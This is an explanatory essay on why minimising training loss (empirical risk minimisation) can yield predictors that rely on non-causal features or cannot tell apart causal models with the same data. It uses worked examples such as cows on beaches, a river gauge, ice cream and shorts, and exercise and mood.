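# Why minimising training loss can fail to learn causal models

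## Training loss, causal models and spurious features

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way to train a machine learning model. Engineers collect examples, each an input paired with the answer they want (the label), and search for the model with the lowest average error on those examples. Image classifiers are trained this way, as are large language models in their first stage of training, where the label is the next piece of text. A causal model describes what causes what, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the system. ERM can reach a low training error without learning a causal model, even with plenty of good data.

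### What a low training loss guarantees

The error on one example is the loss, L(y, f(x)), a number for how far the prediction f(x) lies from the label y. In 1991 Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the problem in the form that textbooks still use. Inputs arrive independently from a distribution P(x), and labels follow a conditional distribution P(y | x). Both are fixed and unknown. The aim is to pick, from some set of functions, the one with the lowest expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution:

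R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))]

Nobody can compute R without knowing P. The learner therefore computes the empirical risk, the average loss on the n training examples, and minimises that:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

This substitution is ERM. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

Whether the substitution is safe depends on how many examples there are and how flexible the functions are. For yes-or-no labels, Vapnik gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − η for every function in the set at once:

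error on new examples < error on training examples + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n]

Here h is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way. A linear rule on ten inputs has h = 11. For this rule, with η = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.098 for 10,000 examples and 0.012 for a million. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, which makes this kind of bound little help, but this problem disappears with unlimited data. With enough data and a flexible enough set of functions, ERM approaches the best predictor, the one with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution.

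The guarantee covers only new examples from the same P, so the inequality no longer applies if the distribution changes, for example when the model is used in another country. The guarantee also does not depend on how f works, only on its loss. With squared loss, the best predictor is the conditional mean E[Y | X = x]. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the conditional probability of each label. Both describe how inputs and labels are associated in the training distribution, whatever the reason for the association.

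### Causal models, interventions and confounders

A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which expresses that variable in terms of its direct causes and some noise. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, dates the framework to the mid-1990s. It is one of several causal frameworks. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, count three major ones and find that they often lead to compatible conclusions.

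Take an invented hospital where Z is the severity of a patient's illness, X the dose of a drug and Y the recovery:

Z = N_Z

X = Z + N_X

Y = X − 4Z + N_Y

The N terms are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Sicker patients get larger doses. Each extra unit of dose improves recovery by 1, and each extra unit of severity worsens it by 4. The causal graph has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The arrows matter because anyone can rearrange the last equation to put X on the left, even though recovery does not determine the dose. The geneticist Sewall Wright added arrows to equations for this reason in the 1920s.

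An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. If the hospital gave everyone dose x, average recovery would be

E[Y | do(X = x)] = x

Observational data, which the hospital records without setting anything, look quite different. A patient who received dose x was probably sicker than average, with an expected severity of x/2, so

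E[Y | X = x] = x − 4(x/2) = −x

No function of the dose alone has a lower squared loss than −x, so −x is the best available forecast from the dose alone for patients whom doctors dose in the usual way. But it has the wrong sign for deciding what dose to give, because severity is a confounder, a common cause of dose and recovery. A million more patient records would only make the estimate of −x more precise.

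If the hospital had also recorded severity, a regression on both variables would return the correct coefficients, 1 and −4. So observational data can be enough to compute the effect of an intervention, provided someone knows the causal graph and has measured the common causes. But Pearl argues that no property of a distribution identifies a confounder, and that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. The alternative is to collect interventional data. A randomised trial assigns doses by lottery instead of by severity, so the recovery rates at each dose estimate E[Y | do(X = x)] directly.

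Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a ladder with three rungs, from bottom to top: seeing (observations), doing (interventions) and imagining (what would have happened otherwise). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples, on the bottom rung. This describes the kind of question a system is trained to answer, but doesn't settle what it might be able to compute once trained.

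### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the standard example. Someone trains a neural network to distinguish photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it had been classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

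That is a thought experiment, but real photographs have produced similar results. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran cow photographs through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal.

The same paper also reports an experiment, which is stronger evidence than a handful of pictures. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from some of the locations. On images containing an animal, its error was 19.06% at the training locations and 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not account for the difference. When they cropped each image to a box around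 the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removes most of the background and roughly halves the gap in percentage points, but the error at new locations is still more than double the error at the training locations. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, so the background explains at most part of the gap.

The cow photographs illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The animal's shape is a causal feature, an input that is a direct cause of the label. The pasture is a spurious feature (some authors say "shortcut"), which is associated with the label in training but does not cause it, so the association can change. Cows on grass and camels on sand make up the majority groups, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and cows on sand and camels on grass make up the minority groups. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture,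 and 90% of those from another. Each country is an environment, or domain, with its own distribution. Merging the photographs without recording the country gives pooled data. Photographs from some other distribution, such as a set full of beaches, are out-of-distribution. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, which here means the animal's shape.

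The claim that shape causes the label needs defending. Arjovsky and colleagues present the question as a dialogue between two students. One cites the view that a handwritten digit is an effect of the number its writer had in mind, so a classifier infers the cause from its effect. The other replies that in most data sets people chose the labels by looking at the pictures, which makes the picture the cause. The cow example relies on the second reading, which does not always apply. If the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the tumour causes both, and no pixel causes the label. A predictor restricted to direct causes could then use none of the pixels.

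A model can fail this way even when the data are correct, meaning here that every cow is labelled "cow" and the sample is an unlimited, faithful draw from the training distribution, in which cows mostly stand on grass. Unlike an ordinary overfitted model, which has a low loss on its training examples and a high loss on fresh ones from the same distribution, a pasture detector does equally well on both. A held-out test set made by shuffling all the photographs and putting some aside will therefore not expose it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this shuffling, which is standard practice, also discards the evidence of which associations stay stable from one source to the next.

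### Three senses of "learning a causal model"

Learning a causal model can mean that a network predicts the label from the label's direct causes alone, which makes it a causal predictor. It can also mean that the network correctly answers questions about interventions, or that it represents the causal graph internally, including the direction of the arrows. A result about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

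In the hospital without severity records, dose is a direct cause of recovery, but a predictor that uses only dose is still wrong about whether raising it helps or harms. Conversely, a person may know that pumping artificial smoke into a room would not start a fire and still predict fire when they see smoke.

Neither ability requires a graph. A randomised trial can measure the effect of a drug without one, and *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) describes a method of searching for the direct causes of a variable without fitting a graph of the rest. Having the graph is also not enough to know how strong an influence is, because an arrow indicates only that the influence is possible. Its strength has to be estimated from data, and hidden confounders can make this impossible with observational data. Even a network that contained the right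 graph and strengths might not use them to produce its output.

Much of the literature is about prediction from direct causes. One reason is a result from Arjovsky and colleagues, who consider every environment that interventions can create without changing the average of the label given its direct causes, with limits on the label's noise. They show that across these environments, the invariant predictors are exactly those that use only the direct causes, and exactly those with the lowest possible worst-case risk. They add that people rarely want the whole causal graph. That seems fair for a classifier that has to work in a new place, but it is less convincing for a system that chooses actions, which has to get the effects of interventions right.

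### How the argument came together

Vapnik's theory of learning and Pearl's theory of causality developed separately. ERM assumes one fixed distribution, while causal models describe how a distribution changes when someone intervenes. Peters and colleagues connected the two by asking how a prediction from a causal model differs from any other prediction. There may be little difference on observational data, but there is one under intervention, because the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when anything except that variable changes. Their method is to gather data in several environments, find every set of inputs that predicts the target in the same way in all of them, and keep only the inputs those sets share. The method needs environments that differ. If there is only one, and the data are jointly Gaussian with the inputs and the target dependent, every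 subset of the inputs passes the test.

That work assumes someone has already listed the variables, which nobody can do for pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training objective meant to find invariant features in raw inputs. They also stated the case against empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in terms that machine learning researchers adopted. In 2022, Kirk and Krueger applied that case to large pretrained models, arguing that more data of the same kind might not fix the problem.

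Arjovsky and colleagues accept that driving training error to zero is a sensible way to look for a function that makes no errors in any environment, provided such a function is available and the data come from a great many environments. But ERM can fail in three ways, which people often confuse.

The predictor with the lowest loss may use a spurious feature. If fog blurs the animals in half of the photographs, the colour of the ground carries information that the outline lacks, and a predictor that does not use the colour has a higher loss.

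Different causal models may fit the data equally well. For example, records of a disease and one symptom can be compatible with a causal arrow in either direction, in which case both models have the same training loss.

Training may also lead the network to rely on a spurious feature it does not need, such as the grass, even when every photograph is sharp and shape alone would bring the loss to zero.

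## Proofs that the best predictor uses features that are not causes

The example of a photograph obscured by fog makes it plausible that reaching the lowest loss sometimes requires using a spurious feature. A short argument from probability theory proves this and gives the exact condition under which it happens. The argument assumes unlimited data and a learner that always finds the lowest expected loss, so the result does not depend on small samples or poor optimisation.

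### The predictor that minimises the loss

Take squared loss, and write m(x) for the conditional mean E[Y | X = x]. For any predictor f,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2E[(Y − m(X))(m(X) − f(X))], which is zero because, among examples with the same input x, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. Only the last term of the equation depends on f. It is never negative and is zero when f = m, so the conditional mean is the best predictor.

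Log loss, another name for cross-entropy, is −log q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to the label that actually occurred. Its average splits in a similar way:

E[−log q(Y | X)] = H(Y | X) + E[KL(P(· | X) ‖ q(· | X))]

H(Y | X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the inputs are known. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Training can change only q, so the loss is lowest when q = P, the true conditional probability of each label.

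In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) work with all losses for which the conditional mean is the only minimiser, including squared loss and, for yes-or-no labels, log loss.

Neither derivation mentions causes, so both hold whether x causes the label, the label causes x, or something else causes both.

### When one more feature lowers the loss

Let C stand for the label's direct causes and S for one more input. A learner that has both can always ignore S, so its lowest possible loss is no higher than with C alone. For squared loss, the reduction that S brings is

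E[(E[Y | C, S] − E[Y | C])²]

This is the first equation again, with E[Y | C] in the role of f. For log loss the reduction is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, S) = I(Y; S | C)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the label Y and S, given the causes C. It is zero exactly when Y is independent of S given C, and positive otherwise. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) uses this identity to train a network that estimates, before a feature is measured, how much it would lower the loss.

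Under log loss, the best predictor uses a feature that is not a cause whenever the label depends on that feature given the causes. Under squared loss, it does so only if the feature changes the label's mean given the causes. A feature associated only with the label's spread lowers log loss but not squared loss. *MinShap* (2026) applies the log loss condition to squared loss too, but this is correct only when the label is binary, since the mean of a binary label determines its whole distribution.

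A feature that is not a cause can lower the loss only if it helps predict the label given the causes. Fokoué (2026) omits this condition in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. His theorem is that ERM on a single environment will use spurious features, because they reduce the risk there, whenever the training distribution contains a spurious correlation. This is too broad. For example, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. If age explains the whole correlation and is among the inputs, shoe size cannot lower the loss any further. If the causes alone already bring the loss to zero, no other feature can lower it, so a network's reliance on a feature such as grass must then come from how it trains.

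### The Markov blanket

A Markov blanket of the label is a set of inputs that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting the label. The smallest such set is often called the Markov boundary. It consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects, provided that there are no hidden confounders and the data are faithful to the causal graph. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from influences that happen to cancel out.

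It is easy to see why effects belong in it, since they carry traces of the label. The effects' other causes are less obvious. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of patients who ignore instructions and eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a patient's glucose reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 18% by Bayes' rule. If the patient's carbohydrate intake was 20, the probability rises to 99%. With an intake of 100 it drops below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains the reading.

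Breakfast does not cause diabetes in this model, and on its own it is not associated with diabetes. The best predictor still uses it to estimate how much of the glucose came from food. Among patients with the same glucose reading, a bigger breakfast means a lower predicted probability of diabetes. Martin and Haufe worry that someone who inspects the predictor could mistake this for a health benefit, and they find that Shapley values, a popular method for explaining predictions, give breakfast a negative score.

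Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, prove that the smallest blanket reaches the minimum squared loss and that every other set of inputs that reaches it contains the whole blanket. The blanket reaches the minimum because the label is independent of all the other inputs given the blanket, so the conditional mean given the blanket equals the conditional mean given all the inputs. A set that left out a member of the blanket would have to reproduce this mean without that member. Wan and colleagues assume that the missing member can take any value in its range whatever the values of the other inputs, so the set could do this only if the mean never changed with that member. They also assume that the mean does change with every member of the blanket, so no such set reaches the minimum. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning*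 (2026) states the corresponding result for log loss, that the smallest blanket is the unique smallest set that minimises the conditional entropy.

These theorems assume that the learner can represent the best predictor. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015), restating a 2013 theorem by Statnikov and colleagues, explicitly requires that the learner be able to approximate any conditional distribution. A linear regression cannot do this, so it might predict better with a column that is redundant in principle, such as the square of one of the causes.

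If the inputs include all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects, and there are no hidden confounders, then the smallest blanket is just the set of direct causes. With unlimited data, ERM then learns the causal predictor without any special method. Forecasting a harvest from rainfall, soil and fertiliser, all recorded at sowing, may be close to this situation.

But *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the earlier finding that machine learning classifiers often solve "anticausal" problems, such as diagnosis, in which the inputs are effects and the label is their cause. If the only inputs are glucose and breakfast, neither of which causes diabetes, a causal predictor assigns every patient the same 15% probability of having it. It's hard to fault ERM for predicting better than this.

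A learner with limited data can predict better by dropping redundant inputs, but this is not a reason to drop the label's effects, which belong to its Markov blanket. In Wan and colleagues' analysis of a linear Gaussian model, a redundant input adds roughly σ²/n to the expected loss, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples, so the increase shrinks as the data grow. Leaving out a member of the blanket adds an amount that more data does not remove. Wan and colleagues also ran 3,450 simulated prediction tasks with 1,000 examples each. Restricting the inputs to the true blanket reduced the error of ridge regression by a median of 35% and that of a neural network by 24%, but that of the lasso, which already discards most inputs, by only 2%.

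### A regression on a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues have a small example in which one can compute everything by hand. They use two environments, but one is enough to make the point:

X₁ = N₁

Y = X₁ + N_Y

X₂ = Y + N₂

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0. N₁ and N_Y have variance 10, and N₂ has variance 1. For example, X₁ could be rainfall, Y the level of a river and X₂ the reading on a gauge in the water, all measured as differences from their averages. Rain raises the river's level, which changes the gauge reading.

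The causal predictor is Ŷ = X₁. Its error is N_Y, so its expected squared loss is 10.

The best predictor also uses the gauge. Rainfall gives an estimate of the river's level with an error variance of 10, and the gauge gives one with an error variance of 1. The best way to combine two estimates with independent errors is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance, so the weights are in the ratio 1/10 to 1:

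Ŷ = (1/11) X₁ + (10/11) X₂

Substituting the equations for X₁ and X₂ gives the error:

Y − Ŷ = (1/11) N_Y − (10/11) N₂

Its variance is (10 + 100)/121 = 0.909, less than a tenth of the causal predictor's loss. A regression on the gauge alone has a loss of 0.952, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the effect.

None of this requires a large sample. With only 100 training examples, the expected loss is about 0.928, according to a formula for least squares from Wan and colleagues. Leaving out the gauge to obtain the causal predictor would raise the loss by about 9 units at that sample size or any larger one.

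The weights are far from the causal effects. Setting X₁ one unit higher raises Y by 1, but the weight on X₁ is 0.09. Setting X₂ higher has no effect on Y, just as pushing up a gauge's needle does not raise the river, yet the weight on X₂ is 0.91. The predictor's forecasts are still correct if someone intervenes on X₁ and leaves X₂ to respond. An extra unit of rain raises the river by one unit on average, which raises the gauge by one unit, so the forecast rises by 1/11 + 10/11 = 1.

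An engineer who knew all three equations and wanted only the lowest loss on this distribution would choose the same weights. The calculation therefore shows that ERM will not produce a predictor that relies on causes alone. It does not show whether a network trained on such data might also represent the causal arrows correctly internally.

### Which changes turn this into a failure

Using the gauge is sensible as long as the river and the gauge behave as they did in training. Whether using it counts as a failure depends on what changes afterwards. The table compares the expected squared loss of the two predictors, both with their weights fixed after training.

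| Change after training | Best predictor in training | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 10 |
| X₁ set to any value | 0.909 | 10 |
| Noise variance of X₂ rises from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Noise variance of X₂ rises to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Noise variance of X₂ rises to 50 | 41.4 | 10 |
| X₂ fixed at 0 | 18.3 | 10 |
| X₂ fixed at 1,000,000 | about 830 billion | 10 |

If the gauge becomes noisier, with variance v, the loss of the best predictor is (10 + 100v)/121. This exceeds 10, the loss from ignoring the gauge, only when v exceeds 12, so the gauge can get much noisier before ignoring it would be better. If the gauge sticks at 0, the forecast shrinks to X₁/11. The error is then (10/11) X₁ + N_Y, with variance 1000/121 + 10 ≈ 18.3. The last row is an intervention that Arjovsky and colleagues mention. Its loss has no upper limit because X₂ can be fixed at any value.

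In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) explain that, for linear models, ordinary least squares is optimal if future data resemble the training data, whereas the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error if the inputs may undergo any intervention, however strong. They add that real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily strong, and that full protection against such disturbances reduces accuracy on ordinary data. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) likewise argues that a fully invariant model may not be desirable even when it is achievable.

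Anchor regression is a method for choosing a compromise between the causal weights and the weights that minimise training loss. In the river example, suppose that the engineer expects the noise variance of the gauge to rise to 5 at most. The weights with the lowest worst-case loss are then 1/3 for rainfall and 2/3 for the gauge. If the variance does reach 5, their loss is 3.3, compared with 4.2 for the weights from training. If the variance stays the same, their loss is 1.6, compared with 0.909. Protection against a noisier gauge therefore adds fairly little loss in this case, but the right amount of protection depends on a forecast of the gauge's noise, which the training data do not contain.

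Strong interventions are sometimes likely because the people subject to a prediction can gain by changing its inputs. Kühne and colleagues imagine a car insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Both are associated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who sees how the quote depends on colour can pay less by choosing a different colour, without changing the risk of an accident. In their simulations, a predictor that used all the variables did well under weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the interventions grew stronger. They found something similar with a light tunnel, a physical device fitted with sensors. A simulated opponent chose among up to 49 settings of the device to try to lower the average prediction. It succeeded only against the predictor that used every sensor, and that predictor had the highest error when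 the opponent had many settings to choose from.

Yet using only the causes was not the best response in the simulations. Kühne and colleagues study a set of features they call the stable blanket, which includes the label's causes. It leaves out every effect of the label that someone can manipulate, and anything downstream of those effects, but keeps the remaining effects and their other causes. They prove that if nobody intervenes on the label itself, predicting from the stable blanket is at least as good as predicting from the causes alone in every environment their model allows. For the insurer, this would mean keeping any consequence of being accident-prone that the driver cannot fake.

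Even a feature that people can manipulate is sometimes worth keeping. Kühne and colleagues give an example, recast here as a medical test for a disease that half of all patients have. The test has a switch. When it is off, the result is always right, and when it is on, the result is wrong with a probability of 10%. People may set the switch however they like, even based on who has the disease. Neither the result nor the switch causes the disease, so the causal predictor assigns every patient a 50% probability of having it, which gives a squared loss of 0.25. A predictor that uses both inputs can keep its loss to at most 0.09, however people set the switch.

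This is a counterexample to a stronger claim in Fokoué's theorem, that any predictor using a feature whose relation to the label varies between environments has a higher worst-case risk than the causal predictor. It doesn't contradict the result that Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe for linear models, where the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error. That result allows every possible intervention on the inputs, but in the medical example nobody can overwrite the test result. The relevance of a proof that the causal predictor is safest depends on how closely the interventions it allows match those that can occur.

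### Shorts, ice cream and a hidden confounder

In the river example, the non-causal feature was an effect of the label. A hidden confounder can produce the same result even when no input is an effect of the label. In Kirk and Krueger's example, a model predicts whether someone buys ice cream (Y) from whether they are wearing shorts (X), but whether it is sunny (Z) is not an input. Sunshine makes both more likely. In their figures, the probability of buying ice cream is 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.25 otherwise. We also assume that half of all days are sunny, that people wear shorts with probability 0.8 when it is sunny and 0.1 otherwise, and that wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream.

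Someone in shorts is probably standing in the sun:

P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.889

So the model should expect them to buy ice cream with probability

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.889 × 0.9 + 0.111 × 0.25 = 0.828

For someone in long trousers, the probability of sun is 0.182 and the probability of ice cream is 0.368. The best predictor consists of the two ice cream probabilities, 0.828 and 0.368.

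Now suppose that someone decides by decree what everybody wears. This replaces the equation for shorts and leaves the weather alone, so half the days are still sunny:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is also 0.575. A shopkeeper who read the best predictor as a causal model would conclude that handing out shorts raises the chance of a sale from 0.368 to 0.828, when it would have no effect.

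Kirk and Krueger's post contains a mistake at this step. Their formula for the observed probability P(Y = 1 | X = 1) weights the sunny and cloudy cases by P(Z = 1) and P(Z = 0), which gives the interventional probability, 0.575. The correct weights are P(Z = 1 | X = 1) and P(Z = 0 | X = 1), because seeing shorts is evidence about the weather. The mistake does not affect their conclusion that the answer ERM learns depends on how sunny the training locations were, since the correct weights depend on that too.

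Without any inputs, the best model predicts 0.575 every time, which gives a log loss of 0.682 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With shorts as an input, the lowest possible loss is 0.569. The difference of 0.113 nats is the mutual information between shorts and ice cream, and ERM gets this reduction by using shorts even though wearing them has no effect on whether someone buys ice cream. If everyone were made to wear shorts, the model would predict 0.828 for each customer and its log loss would be 0.856, which is worse than the loss without any inputs.

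If the weather were among the inputs, shorts would not be in the smallest Markov blanket of ice cream, because they are not a cause of ice cream, an effect of it, or another cause of one of its effects. Hidden confounders enlarge the blanket. *Causal Markov Boundaries* (2021) gives the rule for graphs that contain them. The smallest blanket then also includes the label's "district", meaning every variable connected to the label through a chain of hidden common causes. It also includes the districts of the label's effects, and the direct causes of every variable in these districts. In a data set with thousands of columns and many unrecorded influences, the blanket could be a large part of the table.

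Recording the weather would fix this particular problem. With Z as an input, the lowest log loss falls to 0.444 nats. Ice cream is independent of shorts given the weather, so shorts no longer improve the prediction, and the best predictor uses only sunshine, which is the cause.

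## Why different causal models can have the same training loss

In the river and ice cream examples, using a feature that was not a cause lowered the loss. In other cases, no spurious feature lowers the loss, but two causal models generate exactly the same data, so no amount of it can be used to determine which model is correct. We may then not know what an intervention would do, even if the learned predictor is as accurate as possible.

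### Exercise and mood

Suppose that a survey records how much people exercise (X) and how good their mood is (Y), both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In one causal model, exercise improves mood:

X = N_X, where N_X has variance 1

Y = 0.8X + N_Y, where N_Y has variance 0.36

In another, a good mood makes people exercise:

Y = N_Y, where N_Y has variance 1

X = 0.8Y + N_X, where N_X has variance 0.36

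All the noise is Gaussian and independent. In the model where exercise comes first, mood has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with exercise is 0.8. The other model gives the same values with exercise and mood swapped. Since the means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, the two joint distributions are identical.

A predictor's expected loss is an average over the joint distribution, which is the same in both models, so the predictor has the same expected loss in each, whatever the loss function. The best forecast of mood from exercise is 0.8x in both models, with an expected squared loss of 0.36. But if a doctor set everyone's exercise to x, average mood would be 0.8x in the model where exercise improves mood and 0 in the other.

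A hidden confounder makes things worse. Let Z be free time, with variance 1, and suppose that

X = Z

Y = −X + 1.8Z + N_Y, where N_Y has variance 0.36

In this model, each extra unit of exercise lowers mood by one unit. But X always equals Z in the survey, so the last equation reduces to Y = 0.8X + N_Y, and the joint distribution of exercise and mood is the same as before. It stays the same if we replace −1 with any number b and 1.8 with 0.8 − b. The survey is therefore compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

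### Modelling the whole distribution

A predictor of mood from exercise describes only one conditional distribution, so one might hope to learn more by modelling the whole joint distribution. But there are two ways to factorise it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The log loss of a joint model is the sum of the losses of its factors. For exercise and mood, the lowest possible total is 1.419 + 0.908 = 2.327 nats, whichever variable is modelled first. With other distributions, the two terms may depend on the order, but their lowest possible sum is always the entropy of the joint distribution.

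Large language models are of this kind. They express the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of each token (a short piece of text) given the tokens before it. Suppose the training text consists of survey rows, each with ten yes-or-no answers. A next-token predictor that fits these rows perfectly has the same total loss whatever the order of the columns, and its predictions are enough to compute the probability of any answer given any others.

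*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) shows that many causal models can have the same distribution. For a typical distribution over n yes-or-no variables in which every combination of answers is possible, each of the n! orderings of the variables gives a causal model with exactly that distribution. No two of these models agree on all the effects of setting a single variable. With ten variables, there are 3,628,800 such models, and the order in which the text lists the variables is not evidence for any of them. This argument applies to records of observations, and text that describes causal facts, such as a medical textbook, contains more than observations.

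### Markov equivalence

Observational data can still rule out some causal graphs. If there are no hidden confounders, each variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. This is the causal Markov condition. For example, if rain affects a gauge only through the level of the river, rainfall and the gauge reading are independent given the level. If they were dependent given the level, the data would rule out the graph rain → level → gauge.

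The same independence would hold if both arrows pointed the other way, or if the level caused both the rainfall and the reading. These three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2023) gives Verma and Pearl's 1990 test for this equivalence. Two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows from two causes, and the test counts only colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow.

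The diabetes example contains a collider, breakfast → glucose ← diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent across all patients but associated among patients with the same glucose reading. No other graph on these three variables implies exactly this pattern, so we can infer the direction of both arrows if we assume the data are faithful to the graph. Without that assumption, a graph that connects every pair of variables, with arrows following any ordering of the three, could fit the data with the same loss.

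There are often too few colliders to identify the whole graph. Janzing and Schölkopf write in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) that conditional-independence rules identify a unique graph in only a few cases and often leave a large class of equivalent graphs. With only two associated variables, there is no independence to use, so X → Y and Y → X are always equivalent.

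### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues say that one of the three rungs (seeing, doing and imagining) "collapses" to a lower one, for a given true model, if every structural causal model that matches the true model on the lower rung also matches it on the higher one. They prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, no rung collapses. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of being an exception.

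Experiments can sometimes settle every question about what would have happened otherwise. If a lamp simply copies its switch, for instance, experiments on the switch are enough. But observational data alone never determine the effects of all interventions. For every structural causal model, there is an alternative with the same observational distribution in which interventions have different effects. If some variable in the true model affects another, the alternative can be a model in which one hidden variable causes all the observed variables. If no variable affects another, the alternative includes an effect that does not change the observational distribution.

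Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of a treatment effect that can't be seen in the data. Two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, stand for unrecorded facts about a patient. In the true model, U₁ determines whether the patient is treated and U₂ determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In a second model, doctors treat a patient only if the coins match. Patients with U₁ = 1 always recover, patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 recover only if treated, and patients with both coins at 0 never recover. Doctors never treat the patients who would benefit, because their coins differ, so the benefit never appears in the records. In both models, treatment and recovery are independent, and each of their four combinations has probability 1/4. But treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 in the true model and raise it to 3/4 in the second.

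Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the theorem does not rule out causal inference from observations. It covers every possible structural causal model, and a researcher who can exclude some of them may be able to do better. But the grounds for excluding them have to come from something other than the observations. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a similar result one level higher in the causal hierarchy. No statistical test, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment, can verify an assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual inferences.

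### Identifying the direction with an added assumption

Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that if a model is linear, its noise is not Gaussian and it has no hidden confounders, observational data do identify the direction of the arrows. Consider an example in which X and N are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and

Y = X + N

For every value of x, Y is spread over an interval of width 2. The spread of X, however, depends on y. If y = 0, X could be anything from −1 to 1, but if y = 2, X must be 1. A linear equation for X in terms of Y would therefore need noise that depends on Y. The method doesn't allow such noise, so we infer that X is the cause.

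Prediction loss plays no part in this conclusion. The best forecast of Y from X leaves exactly half of Y's variance unexplained, and the best forecast of X from Y also leaves exactly half of X's. There is even a causal model with the arrow reversed that generates the same data:

X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2) M

Here M is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y, which has a triangular distribution between −2 and 2. This reversed model fits perfectly, and we can reject it only by assuming that causes act linearly with additive noise.

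Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea in 2008 to additive noise models, in which Y = f(X) + N, with a non-linear f and noise independent of X. Dhir and colleagues explain that a model of the same form in which Y causes X generally can't describe data from such a model. The linear Gaussian case of exercise and mood is one exception.

If a researcher fits additive noise models in both directions by maximum likelihood, the model in the causal direction will have a lower log loss. The reversed model does worse only because the researcher has restricted it to a form that cannot fit the data. Dhir and colleagues show that if both models are flexible enough to express the same distributions, their best likelihoods are equal.

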